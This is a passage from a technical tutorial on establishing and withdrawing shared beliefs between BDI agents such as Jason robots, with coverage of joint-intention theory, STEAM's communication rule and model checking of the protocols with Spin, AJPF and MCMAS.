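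The label r2 in r3's belief base correctly records what r2 believes, but it is not evidence about the stairs, because r2 was only repeating r3. So r3 should keep the label until r2 drops the belief, but plan its route with `clear(stairwell)[source(self)]`, which ignores the label.

Something must also cause r3 to execute `-b`. Jensen and Villadsen explain that Jason's belief update function deletes an observation once the agent no longer perceives it. Robot r3 therefore loses the label percept as soon as it leaves the stairwell, even if the stairs are still clear. Its note remains even if the stairs are no longer clear, so the programmer has to connect the note to the evidence that would refute it.

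### Plans for withdrawing a belief

These plans, in Jason's notation, make that connection and then tell the partner:

```
@notice
+blocked(S)[source(percept)] : clear(S)[source(self)]
   <- -clear(S).

@withdraw
-clear(S)[source(self)] : told(clear(S),A)
   <- -told(clear(S),A);
      .send(A,untell,clear(S));
      .send(A,achieve,reconsider(clear(S),me)).

@keep
+!reconsider(P,A) : P[source(percept)]
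   <- .send(A,tell,P).

@drop
+!reconsider(P,A) : P[source(self)]
   <- -P.

@done
+!reconsider(P,A)
   <- true.
```

When r3 sees the blockage, `notice` deletes its note. The deletion raises an event that triggers `withdraw`, which looks up whom r3 has told, takes back the statement and asks that agent to reconsider. `withdraw` must also delete the `told` note. Otherwise, when the stairs are clear and r3 wants to share b again, the repaired plans would find the old note and send nothing.

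The receiver keeps the belief if it can see for itself that the belief is true. If it has only a note, it deletes the note, and its own copy of `withdraw` then sends r3 an untell, which removes the last label from b in r3.

| What happens | r3 holds | r2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| r3 runs `notice`, then `withdraw`, and sends messages 1 (untell) and 2 (achieve) | b[r2] | b[self], b[r3], told(b,r3) |
| r2 processes message 1 | b[r2] | b[self], told(b,r3) |
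| r2 processes message 2, runs `drop`, then `withdraw`, and sends messages 3 (untell) and 4 (achieve) | b[r2] | nothing |
| r3 processes message 3 | nothing | nothing |
| r3 processes message 4 and runs `done` | nothing | nothing |

Like the exchange that created the shared belief, this one takes four messages, the last of which is redundant. The exchange leaves r2 with no belief about the stairs, because an untell doesn't assert the opposite. If r2 should know about the rubble, r3 can run the shared-belief plans again with `blocked(stairwell)`.

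If both robots see the rubble at the same moment, each deletes its `told` note and sends an untell and a request, and the messages cross. Each untell removes the only remaining label, and there is no belief left to reconsider when each request arrives, so `done` ends the exchange. Neither robot sends anything more, because each has already deleted its note.

Simultaneous revision is harmless here because each agent asks the other only to drop the old belief. Suppose the robots share the belief that the fire is on floor 2, and r2 revises to floor 1 just as r3 revises to floor 3. If each asked the other to adopt its new belief, r2 would switch to floor 3 and r3 to floor 1. They would still disagree, and they might keep swapping if each reported its change. With the plans above, both drop floor 2 and then share their new beliefs in the usual way, so each must reconcile two reports.

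### Revising beliefs that conflict

Jason's standard revision function adds and deletes beliefs without checking whether they are consistent. Jensen and Villadsen replace it with one that checks. In their example, one agent tells a treasure hunter that the treasure is at place a, and another tells it that the treasure is at neither a nor b. The treasure hunter's own sensors then suggest b, so its belief base contains two contradictory pairs.

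The revised function removes the less preferred belief of each pair. Jensen and Villadsen rank the agent's observations first, then its own notes, then the plans its programmer gave it, and last anything other agents have told it. The agent therefore discards the third agent's claim about b. The two claims about a have the same rank, so the agent needs another criterion, such as which is older.

Beliefs that the agent derived from other beliefs need more care, because a plan could derive them again. For each derived belief, the function keeps a list of justifications, each naming the beliefs and the plan that produced it. A justification is as strong as its weakest member, and a belief is as strong as its strongest justification. To give up a derived belief, the function also removes the weakest member of every justification for it. Suppose an agent has observed that the alarm is silent and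 uses a plan to conclude from this that the stairs are clear. If it then sees that they aren't, it must also give up either the observation or the plan, and under the ranking above it gives up the plan.

This ranking can make an agent discard a report that has as much support as the shared belief it contradicts. Robot r2 adopted b because r3 asked it to, so b counts as one of r2's notes. If r4 now tells r2 that the stairwell is not clear, r2 discards r4's report, although each claim rests on the word of one robot. A designer can avoid this by having r2 store r3's message under another name, such as `reported(r3,clear(stairwell))`, and derive b from it with a plan. Then b is only as strong as the report, and the function can remove b if it removes the report.

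The function treats two beliefs as contradictory only if one is the strong negation of the other. Jensen and Villadsen note that believing the treasure is at both a and b could also count as inconsistent, but they leave this case out. The two reports about floors 1 and 3 would therefore both stay in the belief base unless the programmer adds a rule that the fire is on one floor only. The function also works on only one agent's belief base. If it deletes that agent's half of a shared belief, the other agent learns of this only if a plan like `withdraw` reacts to the deletion.

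### Why an agent must report a private discovery

So far, r3 reports the blockage only because a programmer wrote a plan for it. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) derive the need for such reports from what it means to do something together.

Their example is a convoy of two drivers, in which A leads until B knows the way home. Suppose each driver merely intends to do his part and they mutually believe this, in the sense of the endless hierarchy. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he must give up his intention, and he is then free to speed away. If B recognises his street, he is free to pull over without a signal. The convoy can fail even if neither happens. If B has engine trouble and stops, A may conclude that B now knows the way. If B expects A to think so, he may not dare to stop.

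Levesque and colleagues show that a pair's commitment to a goal can't be defined like a single agent's, just with mutual belief in place of belief. Under that definition, the pair would keep the goal until they mutually believed it achieved or impossible. But if A alone discovers that the goal is impossible, he has to drop it, so the mutual goal ends before there is mutual belief that it should. The pair would then never have had a commitment that lasts until such mutual belief.

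Their solution is a weak goal, which an agent x has towards p in any of these cases:

| What x believes about p | What x wants |
|---|---|
| p is not yet true | p to become true |
| p is true | x and y to believe mutually that p is true |
| p will never be true | x and y to believe mutually that p will never be true |
| The reason for pursuing p no longer holds | x and y to believe mutually that it no longer holds |

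The 1990 definition doesn't include the last row. That definition lets the pair drop the goal once they mutually believe that the reason for it is gone, but doesn't oblige an agent who discovers this alone to tell the other. The version in Smith and Cohen's overview of the theory includes the row.

Two agents are jointly committed to p if they mutually believe that p is not yet true, that both want it, and that each has the weak goal until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing. Levesque and colleagues prove that each agent is then also individually committed to p. They also prove that when one agent privately discovers that p is achieved or impossible, and won't change his mind about it, his commitment to p becomes a commitment to make the discovery mutually believed. B therefore has to signal when he recognises his street. For the same reason, they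 argue, contracts usually require something one party can show the other, and a contract merely to think about something would be strange.

The same reasoning determines when r3 must report the blockage. If r2 and r3 are jointly committed to reaching the third floor by the stairs, the rubble makes the goal impossible and r3 must tell r2. If no joint goal depends on the stairs, the theory requires no report, even if the robots once shared the belief that the stairs were clear. It also requires no report if the rubble only slows them down, because the goal is still possible.

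An agent has to keep working on the goal even when it suspects that its partner has given up. Levesque and colleagues argue that this is rational because the partner is committed to telling it if the work is pointless, and because a team whose members all quit at the first doubt would dissolve. The drawback is that any suspicion prevents a joint commitment from forming, even if one side only suspects that the other is suspicious. They use this to explain why international treaties usually depend on verification.

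The theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief about the goal's status. They can't when messages can get lost, so r3 could never completely fulfil its duty by radio. Levesque and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the reason for the commitment can include an expiry date. If r2 and r3 agree from the start that their belief about the stairwell lapses at noon, and their clocks are synchronized, both drop it at noon without sending anything. If the stairwell collapses at eleven and the message about it is lost, the outdated belief can last until noon but no longer.

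Smith and Cohen apply the theory to the messages agents send. A request followed by a confirmation creates a joint commitment. When the agent that accepted the task reports that it has finished and the other believes this, both drop the goal of getting the task done. They still have to establish mutual belief that it is done before the team disbands.

### Mutual belief in SharedPlans

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, explain cooperation in terms of what individuals believe and intend, and reject joint intentions. A group has a collaborative plan if its members mutually believe in a recipe, which may be incomplete, and each intends that the group succeed and that the others succeed in their parts. Individuals or subgroups must also have plans for the steps.

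In their main example, Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make the dessert together. They must mutually believe in the recipe for the dessert, but Dan needn't know how Kate makes the appetizer, as long as they don't both need the same pan at the same time. Hunsberger states this limit formally in *Making SharedPlans More Concise and Easier to Reason About*. The whole group needs mutual beliefs about the top level of the plan, including who will do each step and that those agents can do it. Only the agents chosen for a step need mutual beliefs about how to carry it out. Each mutual belief still nests endlessly, but mutual belief covers fewer facts and fewer agents, so the agents have fewer beliefs to keep up to date.

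SharedPlans also leads agents to report discoveries, but less directly. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* compares the two theories using an agent that alone knows the team has finished a step. Under joint intentions, the agent has to make this mutually believed. Under SharedPlans, it reports it because it intends that the team carry out the next step, which the team can't do without knowing that the last one is finished. The agent has to work this out each time, but the same reasoning can produce reports that joint intentions don't call for, such as the coordinates a teammate needs for its part. It would also lead r3 to report the rubble that only slows r2 down, because r3 intends r2 to succeed.

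### GRATE* and the cost of silence

GRATE, Nick Jennings's first system for cooperating agents, worked until something unexpected happened. The agents then lost coordination because they didn't know enough about how cooperation works, according to Jennings in *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving using Joint Intentions*. Its successor, GRATE*, follows a rule he calls joint responsibility, which separates the reasons for abandoning a goal from the reasons for abandoning only the agreed way of reaching it. An agent with either kind of reason suspends its own part of the work, looks for a remedy, and tells the others the problem, the reason and any remedy it has found.

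Jennings and Mamdani (1999), in *Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments*, tested the rule on agents monitoring an electricity network. One agent analyses alarms, another locates the faulty equipment, and a third works out which area has lost power. If the alarm agent discovers that a fault was only momentary, the others are diagnosing a fault that no longer exists, and they cannot tell that it has gone.

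The experiment compared three kinds of team. Responsible agents followed the rule. Selfish agents formed a joint plan in the same way, but an agent that saw the plan fail stopped without telling anyone. Implicit groups had no joint plan, but their members passed on information they knew would interest others. Jennings and Mamdani varied how often the joint work became pointless and measured wasted effort, the number of processing cycles between the work becoming pointless and an agent stopping. They averaged this over the three agents and 100 runs.

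Responsible teams wasted significantly less effort than implicit or selfish groups, and the advantage grew as failures became more common. Implicit groups did better than selfish ones because some of the information they exchanged happened to reveal the problem. Agents predictably waste effort when nobody tells them to stop, but the experiment also shows that casual exchange of information doesn't make up for the lack of a rule about reporting failure.

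The rule also had drawbacks. Responsible teams always took longer to start because they negotiated a new plan each time, and slower messages delayed them more than they delayed the implicit groups. But the responsible teams needed hardly any extra processing power. Joint responsibility requires less than the theory of Levesque and colleagues, because an agent has to inform its teammates but doesn't have to establish that they all believe that they all know.

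### STEAM and the choice of when to speak

Tambe developed STEAM after a team of simulated helicopter pilots kept failing in ways nobody had foreseen. In one case, the commander decided a battle was over and flew home without the rest of the company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the other pilots waited indefinitely for its report.

Each STEAM agent keeps a team state, its own copy of what it takes the team to believe mutually. When an agent privately concludes that a team plan is finished, impossible or irrelevant, and its team state doesn't yet contain this, it broadcasts the conclusion and updates the team state before ending the plan. The message also contains any information the next plan needs. For example, a pilot who sees a tank on the route broadcasts that the team must abandon the route, and adds the tank's position and heading so that the others can avoid it.

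Broadcasting every such change would be expensive, so an agent first weighs the cost of speaking against the risk of silence. Let B be the value to the team of ending the plan properly, C_c the cost of the message, τ the probability that the others don't already know, and C_mt the penalty for miscoordination if they don't. Speaking is worth B − C_c and silence is worth B − τC_mt, so the agent speaks if and only if

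τ · C_mt > C_c.

Suppose sending a message has a penalty of 1 and walking into a blocked stairwell has a penalty of 50 for r2. If r2 is on another floor and τ is 0.9, the expected penalty for silence is 45, so r3 sends the withdrawal. If r2 is beside r3 and τ is 0.01, the expected penalty is 0.5, so r3 doesn't send it. These numbers only illustrate the rule, since STEAM uses the values low, medium and high.

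The agent may also be unsure whether what it has seen ends the plan, for example if r3 sees smoke but can't tell how thick it is. If δ is the probability that it does and C_n the cost of a false alarm, the rule becomes

δ · τ · C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) · C_n.

When a false alarm would be costly, the agent can instead send a message that reports only a threat to the plan.

Tambe compared three helicopter teams. The balanced team used the rule, the cautious team always communicated, and the reckless team communicated only when the penalty for miscoordination was high. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 or more times as many messages as the balanced team. Each team ran on a single computer, and the cautious team could not run in real time with more than six agents in an attack mission or seven in a transport mission.

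In a further test, four pilots flew the attack mission under six sets of conditions. The balanced team completed it every time, sending fewer messages when communication carried a higher penalty and more when visibility was poor. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle in the normal condition because one pilot did not send an important message. In a transport mission, a reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, but it failed when Tambe made the transport helicopters arrive late. A team can therefore manage with very few messages as long as everything goes to plan, and the balanced team probably still sent more than it needed.

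The designer has to supply the costs, and STEAM estimates τ by assuming that teammates in the same place perceive the same things. If r2 is in the stairwell but scanning only for people, r3 will set τ too low and not report the smoke. The rule also assumes that every message sent arrives. STEAM repeats a broadcast that starts a team plan if it gets no answer, but Tambe leaves mutual belief over unreliable channels to future work.

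Tambe also found that all 283 STEAM rules worked unchanged when the team moved from attack to transport missions, but only 110 applied to simulated football, where the players often failed to recognise what their teammates were doing. Similarly, a general plan for withdrawing beliefs is limited by how well the agents can detect that a belief has become false.

### When an agent may stop trying

Practical BDI implementations of team plans often simplify mutual belief further, treating a fact as mutually believed when one agent privately believes that all its teammates believe it. In source-label notation, r3 meets this test for b when its belief base contains b[self] and b[r2], which is half of what a shared belief requires.

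The simplification is riskier at the end of a joint plan than at the start. If r3 wrongly assumes at the start that r2 has agreed to the plan, r3 climbs the stairs alone and puts only itself at risk. If r3 wrongly assumes at the end that r2 has heard about the blockage, r3 turns back safely but r2 walks into the rubble. Sending the withdrawal is therefore not enough reason for r3 to believe that r2 knows about the blockage.

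The label b[r2] gives r3 a better test. It disappears only when r2 answers with an untell of its own, so r3 should treat its duty as unfinished for as long as the label remains:

```
.wait(not clear(S)[source(A)], 5000)
```

If the wait times out, a recovery plan can send the untell and the request again. For this to work, `done` has to answer every request with an untell, even if r2 has already dropped the belief, because r2's earlier answer may have been lost. The extra untell can't start a loop, since no plan answers an untell with a request. If r2 keeps the belief because it still sees clear stairs from where it stands, the label stays and r3 knows that they disagree.

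## Checking that the agents reach the shared belief

Vieira and colleagues proved by hand that their plans lead to a shared belief, yet the plans fail on the most ordinary run. The repaired plans and the plans for withdrawing a belief were also checked by tracing runs on paper. An engineer can check such plans more thoroughly by writing "the agents share b" as a formula and having a program search every possible run for one that violates it. The program needs a way to test whether an agent believes something.

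### When an agent counts as believing something

In 2004 Rafael Bordini and Álvaro Moreira defined belief for AgentSpeak as a condition on the agent's program state. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, restate the condition and build a checker on it. They write an agent's state as a pair ⟨ag, C⟩. The part ag contains the belief base bs and the plans, and C contains the current intentions, the waiting events and the requested actions. Then

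BEL⟨ag,C⟩(φ) ≡ φ ∈ bs.

C does not appear on the right of the definition, so an agent's beliefs don't depend on what it is doing. The definition also assumes a closed world, so an agent believes ¬φ whenever φ is missing from its belief base. A robot that has never heard of the fire therefore counts as believing that there is none. To check properties involving Jason's explicit negation `~b`, an engineer has to store it under a separate predicate.

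Source labels require a small change to the test. Once ag1 has its own note and ag2's report, its base contains the single entry b[self,ag2], so b[self] is not literally a member. The test must instead use the matching rule of Vieira and colleagues, bs ⊨ b[self], which succeeds if the required labels are among those stored.

Bordini and colleagues define desire in the same style. An agent desires φ if the event `+!φ` is waiting or if φ is a goal in one of its intentions, including suspended ones. This lets a formula refer to the period when ag1 is pursuing `reachSharedBel(b,ag2)`.

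### Properties worth checking

Let Shared mean that the four beliefs in Proposition 1 hold together, so the proposition's conclusion is ◇Shared. The formulas below also use □ for "now and always". The operator Does, from the property language of Bordini and colleagues, is true when an agent has requested an action and the environment will execute it next. A formula without an operator, such as b, describes the environment.

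| Property | Formula | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol works whenever ag1 starts it | □(Des ag1 reachSharedBel(b,ag2) → ◇Shared) | A partner that never replies, a lost or refused message |
| The shared belief lasts | ◇□Shared | Another plan that deletes b afterwards |
| ag1 climbs only while the belief is shared | □(Does ag1 go_up → Shared) | A calling plan that continues too early |
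| No label stays wrong for ever | □◇(Bel ag1 b[ag2] → Bel ag2 b[self]) | A lost withdrawal, a false report |
| An agent's own notes are true | □(Bel ag2 b[self] → b) | Adopting b on request without evidence |

The repaired plans satisfy the first property if every message arrives and is accepted. They violate the third unless the calling plan waits for the reply.

The second property is too strong for robots that are supposed to drop a belief when the ceiling falls in. If w stands for "r3 sees the blockage", the engineer can require instead that

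□(Shared → (w R (Shared ∨ w))).

R is the "release" operator, which here means that the belief stays shared until w becomes true, or forever if w never does. A plan that deletes b for any other reason violates the formula.

The fourth property allows brief errors because even a correct withdrawal causes one, between the moment r2 deletes its note and the moment r3 processes the untell. The fifth allows none, so it fails whenever the world changes before the agents notice. Bordini and colleagues found this problem in a case study in which one robot collects garbage and another burns it. They expected that whenever the collector believes there is garbage at its position, garbage will eventually be at the incinerator. The checker found a run in which the second robot burns the last piece while the collector is still standing beside it. The collector has not yet updated its beliefs, so it still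 believes the garbage is there, although the garbage no longer exists and can never be at the incinerator again.

### How a model checker searches an AgentSpeak program

A model checker either confirms a formula or returns a run that violates it. Bordini and colleagues apply one to AgentSpeak as follows.

1. They restrict the language to a finite version, AgentSpeak(F). The engineer sets a maximum for the number of beliefs, waiting events, plans in progress and unread messages. If an agent needs more plans in progress than the limit allows, the check stops with an error.
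2. A translator turns each agent into a program in Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. The belief base, the inbox and the event list become queues of fixed length.
3. The engineer writes the environment by hand, as a process that receives actions and changes what the agents perceive.
4. The translator replaces Bel, Des and the other operators with code that inspects these queues, which leaves an ordinary temporal formula.
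5. Spin explores the combined system. Belief revision, reading a message, selecting an event and executing a step are each indivisible, but Spin tries every order in which the agents can take these steps. A result therefore covers agents of any relative speed.

They also wrote a translator to Java for use with Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker that runs compiled Java programs on a special virtual machine. The Java version needs few limits set in advance and can in principle check systems that include other Java code, but it is much slower. The table gives their figures for one property of the garbage robots on a grid of 25 squares.

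| Setting | Spin | JPF |
|---|---|---|
| Garbage in random places | 333,413 states, 211 MB, 66 seconds | 236,946 states, 367 MB, 18 hours 49 minutes |
| Garbage in two fixed places | 5.25 seconds | 77 seconds |

Removing one source of randomness made JPF almost 900 times faster, so an engineer should vary only what could affect the property. Bordini and colleagues used an old version of JPF and expected a version specialised for AgentSpeak to be at least ten times faster. They also developed a slicing algorithm that runs before the search and removes the parts of a program that can't affect the property.

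### Finding the fault in the published plans

AgentSpeak(F) has no source labels and doesn't allow a formula as an argument of another formula, so the shared-belief plans need rewriting first. The labels can become arguments of an ordinary predicate, and the sender can put its own name into the message. This is ag1's copy:

```
+!share(P,A) : not(holds(P,self))
   <- +holds(P,self);
      !share(P,A).

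+!share(P,A) : holds(P,self) & not(holds(P,A))
   <- .send(A,tell,holds(P,ag1));
      .send(A,achieve,share(P,ag1)).

+!share(P,A) : holds(P,self) & holds(P,A)
   <- true.
```

The formula Bel ag1 b[ag2] becomes Bel ag1 holds(b,ag2), and the other formulas change in the same way. Suppose ag1 starts with the goal `share(b,ag2)`, and the engineer checks ◇Shared.

To refute this formula, Spin has to find an infinite run that never reaches the shared belief. In a finite system, such a run ends in a loop. Here, the loop starts after ag2 has processed both messages and chosen the plan with the empty body, when no messages, events or intentions remain. Both interpreters keep cycling without changing anything, and ag1's belief base contains `holds(b,self)` but not `holds(b,ag2)`. The engineer can trace the run back from the loop to the moment when ag2 chose its last plan. The fault is that the sending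 plan's context was false then because ag2 already had `holds(b,ag1)`.

A further check shows that □¬Shared is true in this model, meaning that no run ever reaches the shared belief. This happens because each inbox is a queue and ag2 always reads the tell before the achieve. Even the weaker reading of Proposition 1, that some run reaches the shared belief, is therefore false when messages are ordered and there is one initiator that starts from nothing.

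### What the model has to contain

A positive result holds only for the modelled system, and the translation's default settings leave out most of what goes wrong in a burning building.

| Part of the system | Default in the translation | What the check then misses |
|---|---|---|
| Message order | Each agent reads its oldest message first | An achieve that overtakes a tell |
| Message loss | Every message goes straight into the receiver's inbox | Every failure caused by loss |
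| Acceptance | Agents trust each other completely | A commander that discards a helicopter's request |
| Choice of event and intention | Events in order, intentions in turn | A custom function that never selects some event |
| Other plans | Whatever is in the program | A plan that somebody adds later and that deletes b |

The engineer can change each of these. For example, the engineer can model an unknown plan by adding an action that may delete b at any moment. Then ◇□Shared fails, and the run that Spin returns shows where a withdrawal plan has to react. As Bordini and colleagues describe it, the default belief revision step removes beliefs that the agent no longer perceives. In the model, this step has to keep notes and reports, or the check will find faults that the real program doesn't have.

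If the model may drop any message, it contains a run in which every message is lost, so ◇Shared fails for any protocol. Bordini and colleagues handle a similar problem with the garbage robots by assuming that the arm may fail to pick something up, but never more than twice. An engineer can likewise allow at most two losses and check that the plans that send a request up to three times always get an answer. This result doesn't cover a third loss, whose probability has to be calculated separately.

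Spin has no clock, so a two-second time limit becomes an event that can happen at any moment, even before a quick answer arrives. All three attempts can then time out although no message was lost. Letting the limit expire only after a message is lost relies on the limit being long enough, and somebody has to measure that on the real robots.

The check also needs a fairness assumption. Spin considers a run in which ag1 keeps acting for ever and ag2 never gets a turn. This run violates ◇Shared but doesn't show a fault in the plans, so the engineer has to tell Spin to ignore runs in which an agent that could act never does.

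### One checker for several BDI languages

The translation to Promela works only for AgentSpeak. Dennis, Farwer and colleagues designed the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a Java library of data structures and reasoning rules common to BDI languages, in *A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages*. Programmers can build interpreters for different languages with it, so that one model checker works for all of them. This work led to Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), an extension of JPF. Its property language combines temporal operators with operators for an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions.

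The library's definition of belief is slightly wider than plain membership in the belief base. An agent believes a formula if the formula matches an entry in its base or follows by Prolog-style rules. Suppose ag1 has the entry `told(b,ag2)` and the rule `believes(A,P) :- told(P,A)`. Its plans can test for `believes(ag2,b)`, but ag1 believes that formula only under the library's definition, which makes properties about such records checkable. Neither AJPF nor the language of Bordini and colleagues allows nested operators, so a belief about a belief has to be an ordinary formula like `believes(ag2,b)`.

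AJPF is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents for a robot's high-level decisions partly because AJPF can check them, for example by checking that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. It names Gwendolen, another BDI language, as one that AJPF can check exhaustively. AJPF checks the agent's actual code before the agent runs, so the check doesn't slow the agent down. A team that uses Jason can check the code it will run this way only if it rewrites the protocol in Gwendolen and uses that version in operation. If it keeps running the Jason version, the result applies only to the Gwendolen plans, and differences between the two interpreters can hide a fault or create one.

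### Checking nested knowledge and common belief

The four labels show what is in each belief base. Whether ag1 has good grounds for its label b[ag2] is a different matter, and epistemic model checkers can test it. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, describe the best-known one. MCMAS defines knowledge as Moses does, and an agent cannot tell two reachable states apart if its own local data are the same in both. To check whether φ is common knowledge, the program

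1. finds all reachable states in which φ is false,
2. adds every state that some agent in the group cannot tell apart from one already found,
3. repeats this until nothing new appears, and
4. returns the remaining states, in which φ is common knowledge.

MCMAS represents large sets of states as compact diagrams, so it doesn't go through the states one at a time. When a property fails, it can display a run that shows why.

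For the shared-belief protocol, let n₂ mean that ag2 has its own note of b. Suppose the channel may lose messages, agents never delete notes, and only the repaired plans send anything. MCMAS should confirm that ag1 knows n₂ once ag1 has received ag2's tell. It should also find that ag2 does not then know that ag1 knows n₂, since ag2's data would be the same if its tell had been lost, and that n₂ is not common knowledge.

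MCMAS's answers depend on what the engineer counts as an agent's local data. If the unread inbox is included, an agent "knows" the content of messages it hasn't processed. If past events are left out, the agent forgets them. The agents in the model also move in joint steps. If every message takes exactly one step and each sender counts the steps since sending, MCMAS will report common knowledge that Jason agents never have, because their reasoning cycles vary in length.

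Some tools check common belief directly. Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, use the model checker MCK for systems in which some agents may crash or fail to send messages. Let N be the set of agents that work correctly, which may differ from run to run. Agent i believes φ if it knows that φ is true provided that i itself is in N:

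Bᵢφ = Kᵢ(i ∈ N → φ).

Common belief then obeys the same fixed-point equation as in KD45, with E meaning that every agent in N believes the formula. Unlike in KD45, whatever a working agent believes in this sense is true.

Alpturer and colleagues studied protocols in which the working agents must all decide on the same value in the same round. Agents can do so exactly when they have common belief that somebody started with that value. Using MCK, they found that agents in several published protocols decide later than their information allows, and they generated better protocols automatically. The method worked on small models. These agents can reach common belief only because they exchange messages in synchronised rounds, which a team of Jason agents does not have.

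*Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) also has operators for "everyone knows" and common knowledge. It models agents in a process calculus, a mathematical notation for interacting programs. None of these tools accepts AgentSpeak, so an engineer has to remodel the protocol by hand.

*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) connects MCMAS to Jason in the other direction, by generating plans from a formula for the goal. MCMAS finds a strategy that achieves the goal, and Léveillé's tool turns the strategy into AgentSpeak plans. Léveillé argues that writing these plans by hand is tedious and error-prone, and that a single mistake can be hard to find. In the example, two agents must dig up a treasure together, although neither knows at first its own position or the other's.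 The tool works through every combination of uncertainty before the game starts, since repeating the check after each observation could be too slow. The same approach could in principle produce a protocol for shared belief, but the goal formula would have to describe the agents' belief bases, and the example describes only positions and the treasure.

### Proof, model checking and testing

| Method | Main cost | What it covers |
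|---|---|---|
| Hand proof | Careful work by somebody who knows the interpreter's rules | Every run, and any belief b, if each step is right |
| Model checking | Building the model, then seconds to many hours of computing | Every run of one finite model |
| Testing with logged belief bases | Setting up the agents, the network and the logs | The runs that happened, with the real code and channel |

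The proof by Vieira and colleagues failed at the step where they claimed that ag2 would repeat what ag1 had done. A model checker doesn't skip steps in this way, but every additional agent, belief or message multiplies the number of states it has to check. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) argues that this can make model checking as impractical as testing a large share of all cases. It considers proof assistants as an alternative. These programs check each step of a proof, so they would have rejected the faulty step, but a person usually has to supply much of the argument.

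Testing would have found the fault in the published plans on the first normal run if somebody had checked ag1's belief base. A test that checks only whether the goal succeeded would have passed. Rare faults are harder to find, since a fault that occurs in one run in a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in 300 runs. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) proposes running the agents in a simulator that jumps from one event to the next. An engineer who controls the simulated delays can repeat a failed run exactly, which is seldom possible with radios in a stairwell.

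For a small protocol, it makes sense to check a model of two agents and one belief first, then test the real program while deliberately dropping and delaying messages. Checking a model that small takes little computation and finds logic errors. The tests show whether the model's assumptions about the channel, the time limits and the acceptance functions are true.

### What each failure looks like in a log

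A useful log records every change to either belief base, every message sent, and every message taken from an inbox, each with a time and the message's identifier. Printing the belief bases occasionally isn't enough, because if ag1 prints b[ag2] and ag2 prints its two labels a second later, the four beliefs may never have held at the same moment.

In Jason, it is safer to log in the Java method that revises the belief base than in a plan whose trigger is `+b`. The interpreter chooses only one plan for each event, so the logging plan may run instead of the plan that should react.

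| Sign in the logs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| ag2 holds b[self] and b[ag1], ag1 holds only b[self], and ag2 never sent a tell | The published plans, which test the wrong label |
| A message leaves one agent and never reaches the other's inbox | Loss, or a partner that has crashed |
| ag2 takes a message from its inbox, but no belief or event follows | The acceptance function discarded it |
| A request raises an event, but no plan starts | ag2 lacks the plans, or no context is true |
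| ag1 holds both its labels, ag2 lacks b[ag1] | Only ag1's tell went missing |
| r3 starts climbing before b[r2] appears | The calling plan doesn't wait |
| r3 waits for no time at all, and its b[r2] is older than its request | An old label ended the wait |
| b[self] disappears, but no untell leaves | Some plan deletes b without withdrawing it |
| b[ag1] returns after ag1's untell, from a message with an earlier identifier | A delayed or resent tell |
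| Both agents hold b[self], and neither ever had b[percept] | Both adopted b on request, without evidence |
| The same tell goes back and forth | Each agent has a plan that answers the other's tell |

An engineer needs both agents' logs to use most of this table. In ag1's log alone, a lost request, a refused request and a partner without the plans all appear as a sent message with no reply.
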